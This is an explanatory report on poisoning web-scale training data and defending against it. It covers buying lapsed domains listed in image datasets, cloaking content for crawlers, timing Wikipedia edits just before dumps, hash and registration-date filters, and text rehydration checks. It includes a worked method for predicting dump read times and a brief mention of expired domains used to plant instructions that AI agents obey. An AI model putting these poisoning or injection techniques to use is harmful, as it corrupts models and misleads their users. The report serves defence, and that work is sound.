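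Nobody is required to publish or check the hashes. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. Most of the datasets discussed here come from research groups and technology companies outside that audience. The organisations CISA addresses could still have some influence as customers by asking their model suppliers whether they verified the hashes when they downloaded the training data.

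## What does a copy stored at crawl time protect, and what does it miss?

A content hash lets a user reject a changed file but can't recover the original. If the maintainer stores every file at capture time and ships it, the user receives each file x_i without contacting the website, so someone who later buys the domain can't change what the user receives. But if the page was already poisoned when the crawler read it, the stored copy is poisoned too. An attacker who knows when a crawler will arrive can change the page just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this attack could have poisoned at least 6.5 per cent of the articles in an English Wikipedia dump.

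### Shipping the files instead of the addresses

Carlini and colleagues call distributing a stored copy of the data the simplest defence against split-view poisoning. Their example is YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million photographs and videos that Flickr users had published under Creative Commons licences. Those licences allow copying under certain conditions, so a maintainer can redistribute the files without asking each photographer.

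If LAION had distributed copies of its images, both research groups in the bakery example would have trained on the picture of the loaf, regardless of who owned the domain by then. Users also wouldn't lose good data when websites re-encode their images. The hash check left only a third of CC3M, whereas a stored collection would have kept every image. Users would still need to check the hash of each archive file, since someone running a mirror could alter it, but a mismatch would mean a bad copy rather than a change to a website.

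Carlini and colleagues nevertheless consider it unrealistic to convert today's URL-indexed datasets into stored copies, for financial, privacy and legal reasons. Storage is probably the easiest problem to solve, since Common Crawl already manages it. But the maintainer or a sponsor would also have to pay for every download, a cost that millions of websites share when the dataset is only a list of URLs.

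The legal problems are harder. LAION has no licence to distribute copies of most pictures in LAION-5B. A stored collection also includes everything harmful that the crawler picked up. LAION could remove its links to child abuse images, but if it had shipped the pictures, it would have been distributing those images itself.

Storing copies also weakens privacy. A person who wants her photograph withdrawn would have to find the maintainer as well as the website, and the maintainer would have to publish a new version without it.

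A maintainer can avoid some of this by keeping a private copy and publishing only addresses and hashes. Users still lose every image that has changed, but the maintainer can investigate the changes. When Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks, they could investigate changes properly only for CC3M, because nobody had kept LAION-400M's original files.

### What a web archive records

Web archives use a standard format called WARC. According to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*, a WARC file is a series of records, each with a header of named fields followed by a block of content. Archive-It's *The stack* says the file includes the crawler's requests, the server's responses and the full payload of each response, which is the page or picture.

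The table shows part of the header an archive might have written for the bakery's photograph. The last column follows the ISO standard *Information and documentation* (2017).

| Field | Invented example | Mandatory in every record? |
|---|---|---|
| WARC-Type | response | Yes |
| WARC-Record-ID | a unique identifier | Yes |
| WARC-Date | 14 October 2021, 09:12:33 UTC | Yes |
| Content-Length | 48,213 bytes | Yes |
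| WARC-Target-URI | bakery.example/rye.jpg | No |
| WARC-IP-Address | the server's numerical address | No |
| WARC-Payload-Digest | a hash of the picture | No |
| WARC-Truncated | present only if the archive cut the file short | No |

The payload digest covers the picture but not the headers the server sends with it, so a user can compare the digest with the maintainer's content hash if both use the same hash function. If an archive omitted the digest, anyone who has the payload can compute it. The digest reveals accidental damage but offers little protection against a dishonest archive, which could replace both the picture and the digest.

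The date and the digest are most useful together. Suppose an archive captured the bakery's photograph in September 2021 and January 2022, and the digest was the same both times. LAION's crawler downloaded the photograph in October, so it almost certainly received that same file. A third party's archive can therefore supply a missing original even when the maintainer never published a hash. A single capture is weaker evidence, since the file may have changed between the archive's visit and the maintainer's. The user also has to check for truncated records, which contain only part of a file.

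IIPC's *warc 1.0*, the specification from an international group of web archives, lets an archive record repeated visits in little space by writing a short note when a crawler finds a file it already has, instead of storing the file again. It also provides for storing DNS traffic, which preserves evidence of which server a domain name pointed to on the day of the crawl.

An archive often has no copy of the lost content. Hong and colleagues found Wayback Machine records for only about a fifth of the dead CommonPool addresses they sampled, and Common Crawl mostly keeps web pages without their pictures. Even snapshot datasets can lose their originals. The Wikimedia Foundation deletes its Wikipedia dumps after about six months. Its *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017* were therefore deposited in the research repository Dryad, in seven languages,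 so that other researchers could repeat studies based on them. These "stub" files list each article's revisions without the text, so they could not replace a lost training set.

### A page that was already bad

A WARC record can prove what a server sent and when, as far as one trusts the archive, but not that the content was safe. If the bakery's domain had lapsed in 2020 and an attacker had bought it before LAION's crawler arrived, the archive would have stored the attacker's picture with a correct date and digest. Every user would then have received the same poisoned file, and it would have passed the hash check.

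An attacker who buys a domain before a crawl takes a bigger risk than one who buys from a published list, because he has to guess that the crawler will visit and, if the maintainer filters the data, that his content will pass. But Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages in its monthly snapshots, so he can look up which lapsed domains it used to visit. Links from other websites will still lead crawlers to those domains. He can also write the captions for an image dataset, since he controls the alt-text on his pages, which an attacker who buys from the published list can't do.

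Older captures of the same site may expose the change. If an archive holds ten years of bakery pages followed by a page of casino advertisements, a reviewer can see that the content changed, and the domain's registration date may show whether the domain was sold. But a careful attacker would copy the bakery's old pages, perhaps from the same archive, and alter only a few of them.

A server can also show a crawler something different from what people see. Each request includes the sender's network address and a label that identifies the browser or program, and the server can use either to choose its response. A server can easily recognise img2dataset by its fixed Firefox 72 label. The bakery's new owner could send the poisoned picture to visitors with that label and the loaf to everyone else, so a person who opened the link in an up-to-date browser would find nothing wrong.

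Carlini and colleagues note that users simply trust websites to deliver the same content to everybody, but they did not measure how often websites fail to do so. A stored copy at least lets a reviewer see what the crawler received. To detect websites that serve crawlers different content, a maintainer could fetch a sample of addresses twice at about the same time, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser on another network, and compare the results. Many differences would be innocent, because websites adapt their pages to phones, countries and languages.

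### Editing Wikipedia just before the dump

On a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, an attacker can change pages for free without owning the domain. Wikipedia volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment would rarely still be there when the next dump was made. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits the article shortly before the dump reads it. The dump then keeps the bad version permanently, even if an editor reverts the article ten minutes later.

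Many training sets are built on these dumps because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. Carlini and colleagues report that English Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and that its multilingual version was trained entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedias.

When the team studied the process in 2022, Wikimedia started an English dump on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each went through its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia published the start time while a dump was running, and the speed was much the same from one dump to the next. An attacker could therefore predict when the dump would read article i:

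t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 and t_0,prev are the start times of the current and previous dumps, and t_i,prev is when the previous dump read the article. If the previous dump read the article 7 hours and 40 minutes after starting, the attacker expects about the same delay in the current one.

Wikimedia does not publish t_i,prev, but the attacker can work it out from the public list of edits because the program reads articles in order. Suppose nobody has edited article 5,000 for weeks. If the dump includes an edit made to article 4,990 at 07:31, the program read that article after 07:31 and article 5,000 later still. If the dump lacks an edit made to article 5,020 at 07:52, the program read that article before 07:52 and article 5,000 even earlier. So t_i,prev for article 5,000 lies between 07:31 and 07:52.

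The team calculated such an interval for every article and fitted a straight line through the intervals of each program. The line was on average 27 minutes from the further end of the interval, so the average error was smaller than that. Predictions for the next dump were mostly within about 30 minutes of the times the team later reconstructed. Dumps tended to get slightly faster and reach articles a little earlier than predicted, so an attacker would want to edit early.

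### How many edits would survive?

A malicious edit fails if it comes after the dump has copied the article, or so early that somebody reverts it before then. To estimate the risk of reversion, Carlini and colleagues searched the comments on every edit from January 2021 to June 2022 for phrases that editors use when they undo a change. They assumed that each matching edit reversed the one immediately before it, and measured the time between the two.

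| Time after the edit | Share of reverts already made |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% |
| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

For an attacker who edits s minutes before or after the predicted time, the team then calculated the share of articles on which the edit would reach the dump:

share = average over all articles of (chance of no revert before the latest possible reading time), counting an article as zero if the edit comes after the earliest possible reading time

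With the best choice of s, the success rate was 6.5 per cent. English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles at the time, so that rate would mean more than 400,000 poisoned articles. Nobody could make that many malicious edits in a day without Wikipedia blocking them, and the team does not claim otherwise. A more realistic goal is the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant their gibberish backdoor. At the same rate, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits, or one every 22 seconds for a day. This would be conspicuous, but the attacker could reduce the work by concentrating on quiet articles or repeating an edit after each revert.

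The estimate is deliberately low, because it assumes the worst possible reading time for each of the two risks and allows only one attempt per article. However, the team picked s after seeing the results. A real attacker could not do that, but could learn a good value from earlier dumps.

The team collected all of these figures by observing Wikipedia and made no edits, since testing the attack would have meant vandalising it. The revert times therefore cover all kinds of unwelcome edits, including honest mistakes, and leave out bad edits that nobody noticed. A well-disguised falsehood would probably last longer than the times in the table.

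The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a multilingual training set, and found shares from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. In 22 of the 35 languages, the attack would have worked better than in English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to dump and change less between dumps, so their timing is easier to predict. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that a language is safe. Slovak and Slovenian, for instance, are edited so rarely that the intervals are very wide, which lowers the cautious estimate.

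### Taking away the attacker's timing

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the way Wikimedia makes its dumps. One is to read the articles in random order. Suppose that a dump takes 24 hours, and that the attacker edits an article just as it starts. If editors need D hours to revert the change, he succeeds only if the dump happens to read the article within those D hours, which has a probability of D / 24. The team puts the average revert time at 2.5 hours, so:

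share protected = 1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.90

The team's own revert times suggest that this is slightly too optimistic. If a tenth of reverts take more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and another 22 per cent take between an hour and a day. The protected share calculated from the table above would be between 67 and 89 per cent.

The remaining 10 per cent is higher than the 6.5 per cent estimated for the attack without any defence because the 6.5 per cent is a cautious minimum. An attacker who knew nothing about the order and edited articles at random at the start of an ordinary day-long dump should succeed about 10 per cent of the time. Good timing would presumably make the attack much more successful, and a random order would remove that advantage.

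The second proposal is for Wikimedia to copy each article as before, wait a day, and apply any reverts that trusted editors made in that time before releasing the dump. Half of all reverts happen within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the share of bad edits that survive would fall from 50 to 10 per cent. Only trusted editors' changes should count during the wait, since otherwise an attacker could use the delay to delete good text.

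A hold is the stronger of the two, because it also works against an attacker who knows the exact reading time. But both depend on somebody noticing the edit. An attacker can choose articles that few people watch or a language with few moderators, and use extra accounts to restore an edit after each revert. Waiting a day would do very little to protect the wider web, because Common Crawl has no editors who review changes to the pages it collects.

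### What Wikimedia has changed since

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The foundation has since rebuilt its export system, apparently for other reasons. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a task on the foundation's public tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, gives guaranteed service levels as the aim and does not mention poisoning.

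The new exports no longer depend on a day-long process of going through the articles. Wikimedia produces them from a table of every page's current version, which it updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. The timings from 2022 therefore don't apply to these files. An attacker would need to know when the daily update takes in an edit. This could be easier than before if every article has the same cut-off time, because there would be only one to predict.

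In January 2026 Wikimedia decided to publish the new files beside the old ones and to make every dump monthly (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The mid-month dump due on 20 January never started. Monthly dumps give an attacker half as many opportunities each year, but their date is just as predictable. The exports follow a fixed schedule that includes the 1st of the month, and a reply in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem* confirms the same date for the database tables.

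*Wikimedia Downloads* now directs users to the new exports, but the old system still produces pages-articles, the combined file of article text, and the Wikimedia Foundation has no plan to drop it. If that system still reads articles in order of ID number, the 2022 method should still work on this file.

None of these task pages mentions a random order or a delay to allow for reverts. An early plan, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, allowed a delay of up to two days before publication, but a delay helps only if the export includes the reverts made during it.

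A laboratory can apply the hold itself, because Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit. After downloading a dump, the laboratory can wait a few days and check whether a trusted editor has reverted the version of an article it received. If so, it can use the earlier version instead.

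## Can domain registration records reveal a takeover?

Registration records can reveal the cheapest kind of takeover, in which a stranger buys a lapsed domain, because the new registration has a later start date than the old one. Users can look up that date years afterwards, even if nobody saved a hash when the dataset was built. But the date stays the same when an owner sells a site or an intruder breaks into it, and for many domains no date is available. Checking the date along with a content hash might let users keep most of the re-encoded images that a hash check alone rejects.

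### Signs of a new owner

A missing DNS record is the easiest sign to check, and Carlini and colleagues used it to count expired domains. A maintainer can spot it before anybody buys the domain. According to *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016), a deleted domain with a generic ending such as .com becomes available five days after its 30-day redemption period ends, so a maintainer who looked up every domain once a month would normally notice the missing record. Once a buyer has set up a server, the lookup succeeds again, and a user checking for the first time sees nothing unusual.

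The registration record lasts longer as evidence. It usually gives a creation date, which stays the same when the holder renews the domain but changes if the registry deletes the name and somebody registers it again. In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) searched older records for an earlier creation date for each newly registered name, and found 1.5 million re-registrations in 32 days in the summer of 2025. The records used to name the owner as well, but registrars now redact most of those fields for privacy.

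Changes in a domain's servers can also point to a new owner. Lever and colleagues built an algorithm, Alembic, that looks for such changes in passive DNS data, which are stored records of past lookups. For a given day, it compares the records from just before with those from just after:

score = (1 − J_hosts) + (1 − p) + ½(1 − J_servers) + ½(1 − J_contacts)

Each J is the Jaccard similarity between two sets of one kind of data: the IP addresses the name pointed to, its main name servers (the machines that answer DNS queries about it), or the e-mail addresses of the people responsible for its DNS records. The p comes from a statistical test of whether the number of lookups changed. The score runs from 0 to 3, and the days with the highest scores are the most likely dates for a change of owner.

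Honest owners change servers too, which can look like a takeover. If the bakery moved to a new hosting company that also took over its DNS, all three sets could change completely and the score would be at least 2, as it would after a sale to a stranger. An attacker could also rent space from the bakery's old hosting company to make the change look smaller. Lever and colleagues presumed that such imitation was difficult and rare.

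New certificates are even weaker evidence of a change in ownership. The buyer of a lapsed domain can get a valid certificate, as Carlini and colleagues did, but honest sites also get a new one whenever the old one expires. An old certificate doesn't prove that the owner is the same, either. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years* reports that researchers at USC and the University of Twente found certificates that were still active after the domain had expired or changed owner.

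HTTP Public Key Pinning, a web standard that let browsers notice when a server's key had changed, could once have helped reveal a takeover. It is now deprecated because it was hard to use and could make a site unusable, according to *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (So, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2022). Even then, a changed key would not have shown whether the cause was an attack or a configuration mistake.

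### The registration-date rule

Of these signs, the creation date gives the simplest test. Let r be the creation date of the domain's current registration, and t_i the capture time of the item:

flag item i if r > t_i

A domain has only one registration at a time, so if the current one began after the maintainer collected the picture, the earlier one must have ended. In the bakery example, LAION collected the picture in October 2021 and the attacker registered the name after the redemption period ended in late November 2022, so the rule flags the picture. A dataset user needs only the current record and the capture time for this check, whereas Muzammil and colleagues needed an archive of old records to recognise a re-registration.

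The registry sets a domain's creation date, so an attacker can't adjust it the way he can adjust a picture to match a perceptual hash. The date can also reveal a purchase made before anyone computed a hash. This matters for datasets such as LAION-400M, whose hashes seem to date from some months after the original crawl.

The user should look up the date after the download finishes. If r is still earlier than the capture time, the same registration covered both capture and download. An earlier lookup would miss a re-registration that happens during the download, and some downloads take weeks.

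The original LAION-5B table doesn't give a capture time for each image, so a user could substitute the date when collection began. The release date would be a poor substitute, because the rule would then miss every domain that changed owners during the crawl, which took nearly a year for COYO-700M. Using the start date has a small drawback, since the rule will also flag honest sites first registered during the crawl.

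Millions of registration records are harder to look up than millions of DNS names. Lever and colleagues reported in 2016 that registries commonly allowed a single machine fewer than 1,000 queries a day. At that rate, one machine would need more than 15 years to check the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M, compared with about three hours for the DNS lookups. Commercial services sold access, but Lever and colleagues considered them too expensive for most researchers. Muzammil and colleagues worked with Infoblox and had a frequently updated feed of registration data, so the task is feasible for an organisation with similar access.

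### Five ways to take over an address

The rule works best when a domain lapses, the registry deletes it and a stranger registers it. It can fail if the buyer gets the lapsed name through an auction or a transfer before deletion, because the existing registration may then continue with its original date.

When an owner sells a domain without letting it lapse, the creation date stays the same, so the rule misses the change. Lever warned in Dark Reading's *Domain Abuse Sinks ‘Anchors Of Trust’* that a focus on expiry could miss other changes of ownership. Alembic might detect the sale if the buyer moves the site to new servers. A user can't compare the owners' names, because most are redacted.

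If an intruder breaks into a bakery's server and replaces a photograph, the bakery still owns the domain. The registration, name servers and certificate can all stay unchanged, so no ownership check will find the attack.

An attacker can also take over an abandoned subdomain without changing the main domain's registration date. Akamai, which sells web security services, gives the example of a firm that points analytics.mycompany.com to a service called "analytics" on Microsoft's Azure cloud, then deletes the service but forgets to delete the DNS record. An attacker can create a new Azure service with the same name, and the subdomain will then lead to it. The same can happen with an abandoned storage bucket, a named folder on a cloud platform, if the platform lets a new customer reuse the name.

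A less obvious way to hijack a domain's traffic is through its name servers. Lever and colleagues describe a 2012 case in which Benedictine University used several name servers, some of them under bobbroadband.com. That domain lapsed, and a search-marketing company bought it and answered every query with the address of an advertising site. The university's other name servers still gave the correct address, so visitors reached the wrong site only some of the time. The university's own domain had not lapsed, and its list of name servers had not changed. *risky bizness* documents a related danger, in which registrars rename old name servers and expose the domains that depend on them to hijacking.

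| Takeover | Does the date rule flag it? | Other signs in DNS |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse and repurchase | Yes, if the registry deleted the name first | Missing record, then usually new servers |
| Sale without lapse | No | New servers, if the buyer moves the site |
| Hacked site | No | None |
| Abandoned subdomain or bucket | No | The DNS record may stay the same |
| Lapsed name-server domain | No | Same name servers, but some give a new address |

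A content hash from capture time would catch a replaced file in every row.

### Changed content and a changed owner

When Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks, they looked for domains that had both changed images and a later purchase date. Each condition rules out many innocent cases that the other would flag. The purchase date rules out a newspaper that re-encodes its picture library but keeps its domain, and the image check rules out a new owner who leaves the old pictures in place.

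With exact hashes, three CC3M domains matched, but two were false alarms because their original owners still held them after a lapse in registration. Three domains are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a recent purchase date doesn't prove that a domain has a new owner.

Muzammil and colleagues argue that such cases should be rare, because an owner gets several chances to recover a name before the registry deletes it. For example, the makers of the image editor Gimp once failed to renew gimp.org, but users reported the outage and the project recovered the name during the grace period. Recovering a name this way keeps the original registration, so the date rule would not flag it. An owner looks like a new buyer only if they miss the grace period and register the name again.

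### What buyers do with lapsed domains

Security researchers have studied the trust that lapsed domains retain for a decade, mostly by looking for malware and fraud. Lever and colleagues compared 179 million domains that expired between late 2008 and mid-2015 with public blacklists. They found that 27,758 appeared on a blacklist only after expiring, or 8.7 per cent of all the blacklisted domains. There were 784 such domains for 2009 to 2012 combined, and more than 9,000 for 2014 alone.

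Malware contacted another, partly overlapping group of 238,279 domains after they had expired. Lever and colleagues treat this contact as a sign of abuse, not proof. On average, a year or more passed between expiry and the first sign of abuse, though the paper's text and table give different figures. A dataset user who relied on blacklists would therefore often detect a takeover late, whereas the creation date changes on the day the domain is registered again.

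Muzammil and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lauinger and colleagues, which found that buyers often re-registered deleted domain names almost immediately, sometimes in under a second. A 2017 study by Lauinger's group examined how registrars compete for the most valuable names.

So and colleagues studied what was left for buyers who stayed out of that race. In 2019 they looked for lapsed domains that had received more than a million recorded DNS lookups, and bought 201 of them for $1,464.64, or about $7 each. Over four months, their servers logged 651 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses. Much of this traffic came from bots that scan the whole internet, but some came from software that still relied on the domains' former services. In the main phase, the team obtained 172 of the 229 names it tried to buy, and other buyers got the rest. A poisoner could choose domains the same way,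 since he needs one with many listed images and doesn't need a short or memorable name.

Some of these domains serve many other websites. Muzammil and colleagues found that netdna-ssl.com, formerly part of a content delivery network (a service that stores and delivers files for other sites), expired in July 2025. Its new owner redirected visitors to a site for unauthorised downloads from a social media platform. Infoblox's customers had queried more than 15,000 of its subdomains. The researchers did not check whether any training dataset lists the domain, but content delivery networks commonly deliver images, so the buyer of such a domain could gain control of images from thousands of websites at once.

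Most re-registered domains do not appear to be malicious. Infoblox's customers queried about 66,000 of the 1.5 million that Muzammil and colleagues found, and the team classed 13.9 per cent of those as malicious. Existing threat lists had missed 3,841 of the malicious domains, and 3,039 of those were gambling sites. None of these studies looked for poisoned training data. But a gambling banner with a caption about rye bread is still a bad training example, so it makes sense to discard changed images from a re-registered domain even when the buyer has no interest in AI.

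Expired domains can also remain in search results. *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company AIR Security claimed to have found 36 unregistered domains still appearing in search results. The company had tried about 2,000 queries typical of AI assistants and examined about 6,500 sites. It was concerned that an attacker could buy such a domain and publish instructions that an AI agent would read and obey. This is a vendor's claim about live web searches, not training data, and the company offered no evidence of mass attacks.

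### A filter that keeps re-encoded images

The signature could also work as a filter during a download. This is an inference, since Carlini and colleagues used it only to look for past attacks. The user would accept a file if either of two conditions held:

SHA-256(x_i') = h_i, or r ≤ t_i

A file with a matching hash is safe to accept no matter who owns the domain. The filter would accept a changed file only if the domain's current registration predates the capture. It would therefore keep images re-encoded by a newspaper that had held its domain throughout, but reject an attacker's picture served from a bakery's former domain.

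The filter could keep many more images than the hash check alone, which rejected 1.8 million changed images in CC3M. Nobody has reported how many of those were on re-registered domains. If 5 per cent were, the filter would reject 90,000 and keep the other 1.71 million. With the 1.1 million exact matches, the user would have about 2.8 million of the original 3.3 million pairs.

However, the filter also accepts whatever an intruder puts on a continuously registered domain. It would let through pictures from a site that changed hands without lapsing, and from an abandoned subdomain or storage bucket. An attacker could no longer rely on buying cheap lapsed domains, but one who broke into a large image host could get every picture he replaced past the filter, whereas a strict hash check would reject them all.

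Users could reduce this risk by also comparing perceptual hashes or image vectors. They would accept a changed file from a continuously held domain only if it still resembled the original, and would set the others aside for review. An intruder would then have to forge a match for each picture. Researchers have shown that this is possible, but it takes more work than uploading a new file. The comparison would also catch many of the error pages and advertisements that honest site owners serve in place of deleted pictures.

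### When there is no date

The filter needs a creation date, and many lookups don't return one. The clearest warning comes from *Tracking research software outputs in the UK*, in which Carlin and Rainer (2025) tested 6,661 web addresses that British researchers had given for publicly funded software. A connection error or timeout occurred for 401 of them, and Carlin and Rainer looked up the registration records of the 191 domains to which those addresses belonged.

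| Result of the lookup | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registration expired | 2 | 1% |
| Registration current | 44 | 23% |
| Error, such as no record or no expiry date | 145 | 76% |

Lookups should succeed more often for an image dataset, because these domains were all behind broken links. Also, Carlin and Rainer were looking for the expiry date, and a record without one may still have a creation date. Even so, a user can't assume that a lookup will produce an answer. A broken link also reveals little about ownership, since only two of the 191 domains had demonstrably expired.

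Takeovers are particularly hard to detect under country-code endings. The registries for these endings set their own rules for expiry and recovery, and Muzammil and colleagues note that many, including those for .uk, .fr and .ca, do not publish lists of their registered names. Where such lists exist, researchers can compare them from one day to the next to see which names have disappeared and returned. Otherwise, researchers depend on what the individual registration records contain.

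A careful filter would treat a missing registration date as a failed test and accept the file only if its hash matched. If it accepted changed files when the date was missing, an attacker could look for lapsed domains under country-code endings whose registries publish no dates. But the strict rule would discard more re-encoded images from those countries than from others.

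## How far do these checks carry over to text for language models?

Most text for language models reaches users as files, so a domain that lapses after the crawl can't change what they receive, and ordinary file hashes are enough to protect the download. The checks work much less well for text that users rebuild from URLs. When a German team tried this in August 2026, only about 5 per cent of the web pages and 8 per cent of the PDFs exactly matched the recorded text. A fresh crawl has no trusted earlier copy to compare with, and an attacker can poison it through a comment form without taking over a domain.

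### Text that arrives as files

FineWeb and Dolma, two large collections of web text, are snapshot datasets. Their maintainers start from a crawl, extract the readable text of each page, filter it and publish the result. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies all of FineWeb and 97 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3.

As with any stored copy, users only need to check the hashes of the dataset's own files. If a file's hash doesn't match, they can fetch that file again from another source without losing good data.

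Text that was already poisoned when the crawler arrived also passes the file hash check. The datasheet in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists every Common Crawl snapshot from 2008 to early 2023 as source material for Falcon RefinedWeb, a text dataset from the Technology Innovation Institute. If a site changed owners during those fifteen years, the crawls could have collected the new owner's text.

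A user who suspects a row can trace it back to the crawl. According to *Falcon RefinedWeb*, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, each row includes the page's URL, the time of the crawl and the Common Crawl snapshot it came from. The URL leads only to today's page, so the user would need to look up the archived one. The institute did not release its processing software, so the user can't reproduce the extraction exactly, but can search the archived page for the suspicious passage. If the passage is missing, somebody may have added it after the crawl.

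### Why Falcon RefinedWeb appears among the exposed datasets

Carlini and colleagues include Falcon RefinedWeb in their table of datasets open to split-view poisoning, even though the dataset ships with its text. They don't explain why they included it. They list it with 276 million items, with 0.24 per cent on expired domains and at least 0.02 per cent buyable for $1,000.

The likely reason is its image links. The datasheet describes the basic version as self-contained, but a multimodal version also links to images that the institute does not distribute. On Hugging Face, each row has a list of image addresses with their alt-text. The 276 million items are probably these image links. They can't be pages, because the public release has 968 million pages.

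The table's entry for *OBELICS*, a similar dataset that combines web text with images, supports this reading. The dataset has 141 million documents and 353 million images, and the table gives its size as 353 million.

If so, about 660,000 of Falcon RefinedWeb's image links pointed to expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 55,000 of those links. Those purchases would not affect someone who trains only on the text, but someone who downloads the images faces the same risk as a LAION user.

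Adding hashes for the pictures would be harder than it was for LAION. The institute worked from Common Crawl's text files, and nothing in the datasheet suggests that it downloaded the images. If it didn't, the hashes would have to be computed from the images now online, so they couldn't detect any earlier replacements. According to the datasheet, the dataset won't be updated, so users can't expect its maintainers to add hashes.

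### Rebuilding text from its addresses

*RefinedGAW* requires users to download the text themselves. The dataset indexes 122 million distinct texts from web pages and PDFs, gathered in 26 crawls of German university websites between October 2012 and June 2025. Its maintainers have all the text but publish only addresses, identifiers and descriptive data. They argue that European law is much less clear about redistributing a collection than about mining it, and they cite LAION-5B as a precedent. They offer a tool for re-fetching the text, a process they call rehydration.

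These identifiers, unlike those in LAION-5B's "joined" release, can serve as an integrity check. Each is the first 128 bits of the SHA-256 hash of the extracted text. The maintainers calculated the hashes years after the earliest crawls, but from the archived captures, so the hashes correspond to what the crawler received.

On 3 August 2026 the team began testing how much of the text users could still recover. For each format, the team drew 5,000 records from the tenth of the dataset with the highest quality scores and 5,000 from the rest. The tool tried each record's known addresses in a fixed order and ran the original extraction process on whatever it downloaded. The table weights the two groups by their share of the dataset. Each row includes the records in the rows below it.

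| Result | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 36% | 40% |
| Gave usable text | 29% | 40% |
| Jaccard similarity to the stored text of at least 0.8 | 9% | 25% |
| Gave exactly the stored text | 5% | 8% |

Three causes explain more than nine-tenths of the failed downloads. For web pages, the file was missing for 25 per cent of all records, the site's current robots.txt file (its instructions to crawlers) forbade the download for 21 per cent, and the DNS lookup failed for 13 per cent. The figures for PDFs were similar. Many of the forbidden pages are probably still online, but the tool obeys robots.txt and does not download them.

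The 13 per cent of DNS failures and the 0.7 per cent of LAION-400M's images on expired domains measure different things. The German crawler followed links only within about 150 university domains, so most of the failures probably come from retired subdomains, such as an old server name under a university's main domain. Registrars can't sell those, so an attacker would more plausibly look for an abandoned subdomain that still points to a cloud service.

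The tool downloaded a much smaller share of the older files. It downloaded 19 per cent of the web pages from the February 2013 crawl and 75 per cent of those from June 2025. For PDFs, the shares were 18 and 83 per cent. After only 14 months, the tool failed to download a quarter of the web pages.

Records with high quality scores survived better, partly because they tended to be newer. Among web pages, 45 per cent of the top tenth downloaded successfully, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. After the team adjusted for age, the gap shrank from 10.1 to 6.3 percentage points.

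A page that still downloads may differ greatly from the version the crawler saved. Among web pages outside the top tenth that gave usable text, the median Jaccard similarity to the stored version was 0.28. PDFs changed much less, with a median of 0.94 in the same group.

These results measure only recovery, because the team did not look for malicious changes or check whether any site had a new owner. A routine update to a university timetable and a paragraph inserted by an intruder would both count as mismatches. The sample comes from institutions that keep their domains for decades, so recovery would probably be worse for a dataset of small independent sites.

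### Hash the file or the extracted text?

For an image, the maintainer should hash the file exactly as it arrived. A language model trains on the words that software extracts from a page, not the page's code. The maintainer can therefore hash either the raw file or the extracted text, and the two hashes detect different changes.

| Change since the crawl | Hash of the raw file | Hash of the extracted text |
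|---|---|---|
| The site redesigns its menu | Fails | Passes if the extractor drops menus |
| The main text shows a new date | Fails | Fails |
| The PDF is the same, but the text recognition gives a slightly different result | Passes | Fails |
| An attacker adds a sentence to the main text | Fails | Fails |
| An attacker adds text that the extractor drops | Fails | Passes, but the added text never reaches the model |

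For web pages, hashing the extracted text is better than hashing the raw file. A page's code often changes when its words do not, for example when a site updates its menu or visitor-tracking script. If the code is identical, a consistent extractor produces the same text, so a raw-file hash could not have accepted more than the 5 per cent of web pages that passed the text check in *RefinedGAW*, and would probably have accepted fewer.

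PDFs have the reverse problem, because the extracted text can change even when the file does not. The team converted each page to an image and used a neural network to read the text, and the output can vary with the hardware and with how the software groups the pages. Of the PDF records in the sample, 23 per cent led to a file byte-for-byte identical to the archived one, but only 36 per cent of those identical files gave the stored text. A text hash would therefore have rejected nearly two-thirds of the unchanged PDFs.

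Multiplying the two percentages gives 8.3 per cent of all PDF records, which is about the share that reproduced the stored text exactly, so almost all of the exact matches must have come from unchanged files. A raw-file hash would have kept nearly three times as many PDFs as the text hash, without accepting any altered ones. It also takes less computing time to check. Reading the 15 million distinct PDFs took the team about 10,000 hours on H100 processors, or 2.4 seconds per file, and a user with a text hash must spend that time on each file before learning whether it is genuine.

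The best arrangement is probably to publish both a file hash and a text hash, and accept a document if either matches. A matching file hash means that the user has the original document, while a matching text hash means that the words are the original ones even if the rest of the file has changed.

The text hash protects only the text that the user checked. Suppose a user verifies a page with one extractor but trains on the output of another. An attacker who knows this can put poison in a part of the page that the first extractor drops and the second keeps, such as the comments. The user should train on the same string that passed the check.

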